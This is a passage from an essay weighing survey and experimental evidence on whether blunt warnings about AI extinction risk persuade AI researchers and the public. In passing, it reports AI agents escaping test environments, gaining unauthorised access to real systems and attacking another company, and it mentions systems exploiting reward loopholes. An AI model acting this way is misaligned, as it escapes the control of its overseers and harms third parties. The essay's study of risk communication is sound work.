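Five of the eight pieces were by people known for machine-learning or AI research: Jacob Steinhardt's series of blog posts on how AI systems change in kind as they grow, Sam Bowman's article for language researchers, John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment, Stuart Russell's short warning, and Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment work. Another was Gates's talk on what AI researchers think about AI. The other two, an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith,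 were among the most direct about catastrophe.

| Question | Order, from highest score to lowest |
|---|---|
| How much did you like it? | Steinhardt; Gates; Schulman, Russell and Bowman; Christiano and Cotra; Carlsmith |
| How far do you agree with it? | Steinhardt; Bowman, Schulman, Gates and Russell; Cotra and Carlsmith |
| How informative was it? | Steinhardt; Gates; Bowman; Cotra, Christiano, Schulman and Russell; Carlsmith |

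In their comments, participants repeatedly objected to philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or an emphasis on fears. They wanted evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. Gates noted that people already concerned about AI risk liked the texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, and so might choose badly when picking something to send to a colleague.

The effect of fear is hard to isolate in these scores. Carlsmith's talk was long, and it was the most philosophical of the eight texts as well as one of the most alarming. Every participant received the texts in the same order, so an early one could have influenced the response to a later one. Participants may also have been polite about a talk by one of the people running the study.

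A more basic problem is that researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. A commenter on the pilot observed that a text unrelated to AI risk could have won. Steinhardt's posts came close to being such a case, since they discuss the risk mainly in part of the last instalment. Readers also tend to like undemanding texts. The pilot is decent evidence about which introduction researchers would finish without irritation, which matters to anyone hoping for a second conversation. But Gates and Burns did not report whether any of the eight texts changed a reader's view of the danger.

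### What a softer opening might cost

Some readers of the pilot worried that a gentler introduction would draw people into the wrong work. A researcher who joins because robustness is an interesting problem may spend a career on image classifiers that confuse road signs. That work is useful but does little about systems that escape human control. Similarly, Hobbhahn found that many academics were more eager to relabel their current topic as safety than to change it. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post added that academics already confused AI safety with fairness or self-driving cars, and would continue to if nobody mentioned existential risk.

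The objection is a good one against leaving the danger out altogether, but it is weaker against Hobbhahn's practice of bringing it up later in the same conversation. If starting with technical topics attracts twice as many researchers as starting with the danger, it still puts more people on relevant problems as long as the share of recruits who end up working on them is more than half as large. Neither Hobbhahn nor Gates and Burns measured that share, but a campaigner who counts only new recruits will overrate the technical approach.

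### Why experts might resist alarm

Hobbhahn's simplest explanation is that listeners cannot see how AI would get from its current state to killing everyone. Most people doubt a claim that overuse of fertiliser will wipe out humanity, because they cannot picture how one would lead to the other. A researcher who has never heard how AI could cause extinction is in the same position. If this is the obstacle, a more forceful warning won't help, but a detailed account of how things could go wrong might.

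Listeners may also suspect the speaker's motives. Hobbhahn compared their reaction to how people respond to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Claims about extinction are similar because the stakes are so large that they seem to make up for weak evidence. Someone who sees the claims this way will trust the speaker less as the predicted outcome gets worse.

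Older researchers have also lived through waves of excitement about AI that came to nothing, and a prediction of superhuman machines can sound like the next one. A less charitable explanation is that professors owe their status to their present field, so they have a reason not to accept that it is dangerous or that something else matters more. Either explanation would make senior people more dismissive, and Hobbhahn's few conversations with professors are not enough to tell them apart. Hobbhahn mentioned a third possibility, that a professor finds it easy to brush off a student.

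Ruthenis's advice to show experts what they already know in a new light, instead of adding assertions, fits most of these explanations. Suppose someone tells a specialist in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, that a superintelligent machine would seize power. She can reject the claim because it resembles nothing she knows about such systems. Now suppose they remind her that the systems she trains often find loopholes in the reward, and ask what a far more capable system would do with one. She supplies most of the argument herself, can see how the danger could develop from present systems, and doesn't have to trust the speaker. This plausibly explains why technical openings worked better for Hobbhahn, although a test would need to compare a reframing with an assertion that reached the same conclusion.

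### A randomised comparison

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to an experiment on alarm. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of them were academics and ten were safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again.

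One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, tells a vivid, emotional story about the near future. Another came from Russell's warning, which Gates and Burns had also used. The third was by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who warned in 2000 about several new technologies, and the last was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no significant effect of any passage and took this as a sign that experts have stable world views that a short text does not change.

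The study was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly spread. With groups that size, a simple comparison of scores has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, with a *d* of about 0.85. That is roughly three times the average Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. Asking the same people before and after makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough. Field's result makes it unlikely that the emotional passage drove away large numbers of experts, but alarm could still work somewhat better or somewhat worse than calm.

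Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four. Pilot participants also preferred his warning to Cotra's essay and Carlsmith's talk. Russell describes a real danger, and he writes as the co-author of a standard AI textbook. Researchers evidently tolerate bad news from someone whose expertise they recognise. Several complaints in Field's survey were about the quality of the reasoning. One participant saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending a trend line into the future.

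Field also asked how well participants knew some ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Participants who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated or to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

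Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. If so, explaining the risks might work better than raising alarm, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the ten safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry a great deal, could by themselves produce part of the correlation.

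The survey's best evidence on Holtman's first premise is that 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of participants must therefore have agreed with both statements. Being concerned is a weaker position than wanting the whole field to change its priorities, but these answers show that a researcher can take the problem seriously and still think the warnings are exaggerated.

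### Extinction as a belief and as a worry

A much larger survey by researchers at University College London seems to show that few AI researchers are worried about extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Existential risk was named in 3.4% of them. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) were more common. Hobbhahn had also noticed that most people in Tübingen found deliberate abuse of AI far more believable than unintended harm.

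The 3.4% leaves out some people with closely related worries. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, and smaller groups named advanced AI, safety in general or the disempowerment of humans. Together, the five categories add up to only 12%, even though some people are counted more than once because O'Donovan and colleagues put each answer in up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete, but maintains that such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns.

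AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning authors since 2016, got a very different impression when it asked instead, in December 2024, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. About half of the 1,580 people in the analysis gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%.

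Critics think the form of the question inflates such answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the previous round may have leaned towards an alarmist view. In that round, the share giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters at all. The opposite criticism applies to the London question, which allows only one main worry. A person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about losing their job.

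The two results are compatible if many researchers accept that there is a risk without feeling much fear of it. Such researchers already think AI might kill everyone, so hearing it again gives them no new reason to act. Being told that it certainly will doesn't either, because that contradicts their own estimate. The surveys cannot show whether fear would influence researchers, because they recorded opinions without trying to change them. Both surveys also had response rates of about 10% or less, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

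Researchers who expect powerful AI tend to be more concerned about it, as Hobbhahn had guessed. In the London survey, existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) was inevitable, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not think AGI inevitable were much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%), which supports the idea that sceptics hear warnings as one more exaggeration. But O'Donovan and colleagues also found that people who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so convincing researchers that AGI is coming does not determine how they will want to respond.

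### Alarm from inside the companies

By late 2026, the conditions Hobbhahn described had changed considerably. In 2022, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. By the end of 2024 they had moved that date to 2042, so a warning about powerful AI should seem remote to fewer of them. Even the later estimate is now old, and so is the London survey. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the London survey came before reasoning models, which are AI systems that work through a problem at length before answering.

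It has also become easier to see how present systems could lead to disaster. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* observes that earlier arguments about catastrophe often concerned hypothetical systems, while recent ones concern what existing models have done. Someone explaining the risk can now start with a security report, such as one about the incident in the summer of 2026 when about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills.

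The people giving the warnings have also changed. Participants in Gates and Burns's pilot had asked to hear from AI researchers, and in September 2026 AI researchers' warnings made the news. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future, and that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Christiano, whose technical talk had received a lukewarm response from the pilot's readers, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

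Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented, so the series is a poor guide to what most researchers think.

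A small poll taken just after these warnings suggests that researchers are worried but not desperate. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad, and most still thought the main dangers lay in how people would use it.

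Cybernews did not poll the same people before September, so nobody can say how much of this concern the warnings caused. If Hobbhahn was right about why alarm failed in 2022, alarm should meet less resistance now that listeners have seen AI systems misbehave and know some of the people who are frightened. His advice about certainty holds up better than his advice about order, because a researcher who thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance still has good reason to distrust anyone who calls it inevitable.

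## The case for blunt warnings, and tests on the public

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, believes people who fear a catastrophe from AI have harmed their cause by playing down the danger. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025), he urged them to say what they believe, loudly and often, even if they work in AI policy. He was about to publish a book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. Soares's essay is mainly about officials and the public, but most of its reasoning would also apply to researchers, and it contradicts Ruthenis and Holtman's cautious advice.

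### Why bluntness might persuade

Soares argues that listeners notice how a speaker feels about a claim and tend to copy the feeling. An audience will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and is more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as serious and widely recognised. Soares thinks speakers have good grounds for this confidence, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field have also warned of the danger.

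Hedged messages can also look evasive. Many people worried about superintelligence talk to officials about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect a better reception. In the LessWrong thread under the essay, Nate Soares replied that the milder topic is often no more welcome, and that it uses up time the speaker could have spent on the real worry. It can even make opponents of people who agree about superintelligence but not about the milder issue.

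A weak proposal raises the same suspicion. If AI companies are about to kill everyone, asking them for an annual report makes little sense, and Soares thinks people can tell when something is "fishy". Listeners who cannot judge the technical argument can still notice that an apologetic tone and a modest request don't match a warning of extinction, and reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't really believe it.

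This reasoning does not require anyone to be afraid, so it could hold even if fear appeals did nothing. It also implies that a recruiter who privately expects a catastrophe but calmly presents safety research as an interesting technical niche gives listeners no reason to think it matters more than other niches. Asking someone to change career, by contrast, is a request large enough to fit the danger.

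Several people in the thread accepted part of this. One commenter, who does not believe the book's thesis, agreed that speakers should sound unashamed but pointed out that the claim can be modest. For example, a person can say with complete confidence that the threat to humanity is real and that society should do more about it, which is nearly the message Holtman recommended.

Another commenter thought it a mistake to treat beliefs as obvious when the audience does not find them obvious. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend, and narrowed the advice to starting with the belief that companies are recklessly trying to build machine superintelligence with little idea of what they are doing. Soares argued that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and people who put it at 90% share this belief, but spend so long arguing with each other that they forget they agree. A third commenter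 could not honestly start there, because someone at 25% may think that many ways of stopping AI development would make things worse, and so cannot simply call for it to stop.

Some feared that talk of extinction would trigger the reaction Hobbhahn had compared to Pascal's mugging. Soares blamed that reaction on speakers who argue that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention, and said that hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the chance is tiny. In reply, a commenter cited Quintin Pope, a well-known critic of Yudkowsky's arguments, who had put the chance at about 1%.

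The sharpest conflict with Holtman is over people who expect the worst, because Holtman wanted even them to make only the modest case for more safety work. They believe that case, so they wouldn't be lying, but they would be leaving out their main reason. Whether the omission does any harm probably depends on whether listeners find out. An unknown doctoral student might be able to keep that reason private, but Yudkowsky could not, because anyone can look up what he thinks.

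### The book, the dinner and the Californian bill

Soares's main evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. They also reached people such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry through distant personal connections. Most of the people they reached this way gave a solid endorsement.

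Soares openly described how this evidence had been filtered. Few of the celebrities he and his co-author emailed without an introduction replied, and the two lost track of whom they had asked, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book privately. Most people who work in AI also declined, perhaps more because of their employers' wishes than their own opinions. But they are the people a recruiter for safety research most needs to persuade, and the book's endorsements provide very little evidence about them.

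Soares also described a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests had been encouraged to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence could wipe out humanity in a process that could begin within three years. The story illustrates how cautious speakers can underestimate an audience. But the official held this view before the dinner, so the story does not show that blunt speech changes minds.

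Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047 disagree about whether blunter warnings would have helped it become law. The Californian bill, as Soares describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While its supporters were drafting it, Soares advised them to name the threat of extinction and propose regulation strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been milder still. Soares drew the opposite lesson from remarks by Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and by J. D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from competition. Neither was treating AI as a threat to human survival, and Soares thought this was because the people asking for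 regulation had not described it as one.

Soares admitted that the episode fits both views. A critic in the thread asked who would have switched to supporting the bill because it was stronger, since the companies and investors lobbying against it surely would not. Soares replied that, as best he could recall, the original advice had come with a warning that following it would make the bill less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation. This means a blunt message can fail at one aim and still succeed at another.

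The success of blunt warnings may also depend on timing. Soares's friend found the endorsements surprising, but noted that courage might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025. Another commenter remembered strong resistance in 2023 to printing the words "extinction" and "AGI" in a report. The critic who had asked about the bill thought that politicians in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, Soares may be crediting bluntness with a change that would have happened anyway.

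### Is a blunt warning a fear appeal?

A book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* looks like a fear appeal. So does one of the sentences Soares offered as a model of courage: "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." The psychologists who tested fear appeals classified messages by the danger they described, so they would have classified both as fear appeals regardless of tone.

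In an essay for MIRI, Soares writes that cowardice means leaving out content and has nothing to do with tone. He also warns that seeming arrogant or overconfident annoys people and can cause a backlash. A surgeon who calmly tells a patient that a tumour will be fatal without an operation is being blunt in Soares's sense, while a colleague who anxiously hints at complications is less blunt but more alarming. A blunt message can also be fairly unthreatening. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and says so to everyone who asks, is also following Soares's advice in full.

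So Holtman's objection to making people "deeply afraid" applies to only some blunt warnings, mainly those from speakers who think catastrophe is close to certain. The experiments that follow compare messages with different content. They don't test whether the same claim works better from a confident speaker than an embarrassed one, or whether the same warning works better with a strong proposal than a weak one. Soares's claims about social cues and fishiness are therefore plausible but untested.

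### Messages that raise the sense of risk

An Oxford master's student, Johanna, ran the closest thing to a direct test of fear against hope. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, one of which was a control. The other three each read a version of an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One version covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Everyone then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

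The fearful article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. It cut the share of people who chose 1 to a third of the control group's, and raised the share who chose 7 from 2% to 9%. Johanna attributed most of the effect to the fear readers felt. Readers also found the fearful article less credible than the others, which weakened the effect. Researchers in Field's survey had complained about drama without evidence, and ordinary readers apparently discount it a little too.

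Critics of existential warnings often worry that people who are thinking about extinction will stop caring about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The warnings would then backfire through a side effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group saw five headlines with their opening lines about AI's existential risks, another saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

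Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, treats this as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals from immediate harms. It adds that warnings could still distract institutions by affecting what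 they fund or regulate, which no survey of individuals can rule out.

An evening with Soares at Harvard on 11 March 2026 was a much stronger intervention than five headlines. It consisted of a 13-minute talk based on the book, about 35 minutes of conversation in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

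Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. These figures are midpoints of broad answer categories, so the mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, better shows the size of the change. Most people did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much attendees had already heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
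|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits Ruthenis's belief that repeating the case for doom to people who already know it is hopeless, but ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers, are far too few to establish it. These experts had rated their familiarity with arguments about AI risk, so they were not necessarily machine-learning researchers. People who spend an evening at a talk with this title are likely to be sympathetic already, and the audience's median estimate before the talk was far above the one machine-learning researchers had given in surveys. There was no comparison group, one of the two people reporting the results had given the talk, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they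 had just met.

The answers about priorities are more useful for the argument over recruitment. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or more. So at least 36% wanted it to be a priority while putting the risk below 40%. This supports Holtman's first premise, that people can agree the problem deserves more effort without thinking catastrophe is likely. Because agreement was already high, the talk had little room to increase it. Agreement rose to 96%, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

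### Messages that win support for action

Raising the sense of risk does not guarantee support for doing something about it. Johanna asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Readers of the hopeful article were the most supportive, though the differences between the articles were not significant. Fear increased support for regulation, but so did the belief that regulation would work, which the hopeful article was better at creating. This resembles the finding about response efficacy in health campaigns.

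The fearful article did best on the question of a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear made people more likely to support the pause, and hope made them less likely to. A person who thinks experts are making progress has less reason to want a pause. Both the fearful and the hopeful articles slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and to talk about them within six months.

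Johanna warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles, such as the quality of their examples, may explain part of the result. Still, it is the only one of these studies in which people read frightening and reassuring accounts of the same danger. Which account worked better depended on what the communicator wanted readers to support.

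*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyzed an opinion survey and ran no experiment, found that support for legal regulation depended largely on whether respondents thought current policy was adequate. This suggests why people can worry about AI without supporting regulation. Someone who is terrified of AI has little reason to ask for a new law if they think the government has it under control, or that no government could control it.

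Messages about extinction did worst in a test run by people who want more regulation of AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which would make people most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 such questions, seeing each message about three times.

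Messages about jobs scored highest, closely followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low ranking by saying that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They cite the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book as an example of a message that gets attention and is then dismissed.

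The ranking is good evidence that a campaigner who wants signatures from the general public should start with jobs or children. It does not show that warnings about extinction put people off, because the method only compares messages with each other, and the worst of the 18 could still be better than silence. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. People are also not always good at predicting what will make them act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

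The research firm Engagious found that a concrete example could make a warning about catastrophe more convincing. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which participants turned a dial to show, moment by moment, how they felt about what they were hearing. Conservative and liberal men and women were tested in separate groups. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Most participants had not heard of the attack. Many were horrified, and risks that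 had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious gave no participant numbers or scores, and the two rounds differed in other ways. For example, the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people stupid. In July, participants had supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These policies included government testing of AI systems and a compulsory way to switch them off. A campaigner who only wants these policies could therefore leave extinction out, but would then face Soares's criticism that nobody will understand what the policies are for.

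### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, a blunt warning reached far more people than any experiment could. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million views.

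Coxon's post attracted far more attention than similar warnings from other people who had resigned, and bluntness alone cannot explain the difference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with the posts of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and received 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and received about a million in two days. The contrast with Leike seems to support Soares, because Leike's complaint that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" sounds like a quarrel about management, while Coxon said that people might die. But Sharma was also blunt, writing that the world was in peril, and Coxon's post received about a hundred times as many views as his.

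Coxon had some advantages in credibility. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so nobody could easily accuse him of advertising his employer's product. Several safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger confirmed that they believed AI could kill everyone, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, behaviour Soares had criticised a year earlier.

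Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was the audience. Opinion in the United States had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September large majorities opposed having one nearby. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. People who were already angry with the industry were ready to hear an insider condemn it. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Luck with timing, or with who shared the post first, can start one.

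Within about two days, Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Soares had earlier quoted Cruz as an example of a politician who saw AI as just another industry. Too much had happened at once for anyone to say what changed his tone. He may have been responding to Coxon, the summer's incidents, voters' dislike of data centres or the approaching election.

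Fortune's AI reporter complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and with no idea what to do next. In Witte's model, this is a complaint about efficacy. It is only partly fair to Coxon, whose post gave researchers at AI companies something to do, though not most of his 100 million readers. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he was optimistic about coordination between companies, thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements to slow down more feasible, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary. He ended by asking the researchers whether they would stay quiet because progress felt inevitable, or use the moment to push for different conditions.

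Coxon's closing appeal is the part of the story closest to recruitment, but he asked researchers to pressure their employers, not to take up safety research. He had stopped doing capabilities research at Anthropic, but leaving capabilities work does not make someone a safety researcher. We can't tell from view counts and senators' remarks how many researchers did what he asked.

### Concern before and after the incidents of 2026

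That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Many people expected incidents like these to persuade people where arguments had failed. Polls from before and after the incidents are mixed, partly because pollsters kept changing the question.

Belief in the danger was already common before the summer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and put AI in their top two. This lack of urgency is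 a bad sign for anyone who hopes that convincing people of the danger will be enough to make them act.

In September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures look much higher than June's 27%, but people can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely, so the polls do not measure how far opinion moved.

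Quinnipiac did repeat one question, and the answers hardly changed. In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. After the incidents, the resignation and weeks of headlines, the figure was 53%. This suggests that the incidents did not turn Americans against AI in general. However, the question was about daily life, and people can reasonably think that a model breaking into another company's computers does not affect theirs.

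Over a longer period, concern rose among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Three years of open letters, resignations and bestselling predictions of doom had apparently not made conservatives more worried, which is consistent with Engagious's finding that warnings from company heads did not convince them. YouGov's figures cannot show whether the Hugging Face story would have worked on conservatives outside a focus group, because most of them may never have heard it.

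People also disagreed less about what to do than about how afraid to be. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Their fears differed somewhat from the ones Soares and Coxon had described. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

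### Why the results conflict

Existential warnings were effective at Harvard and in Johanna's experiment but came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking. Much of this conflict disappears when the results are grouped by what the researchers measured and what they compared the warnings with.

| Outcome | Compared with | How the existential or fearful message did | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | No message | Better | Hoes and Gilardi; Johanna |
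| Perceived risk | A hopeful article | Better | Johanna |
| Estimated chance of catastrophe | The same people beforehand | Higher, mostly among newcomers | Kestin and Soares |
| Support for a regulator | A hopeful article | No clear difference | Johanna |
| Support for a pause | A hopeful article | Better | Johanna |
| Expected willingness to act | Messages on other AI harms | Worst of six themes | Trippenbach and colleagues |

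Warnings about extinction raised concern compared with no message at all, so these studies give no evidence that such warnings backfire in the strict sense of reducing concern. The warnings did better or worse than a more hopeful account of the same danger, depending on the aim, and did badly only against messages about a different subject. A message about lost jobs may well collect more signatures than one about extinction, but a recruiter for AI safety research cannot simply change the subject, because someone worried about jobs has no particular reason to study how to control a superintelligence.

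None of the studies measured career change, and hardly any participants could have moved into safety research. The closest outcome to recruitment was a small rise in people's intentions to read and talk about the risks, which Johanna found after both the hopeful article and the fearful one.

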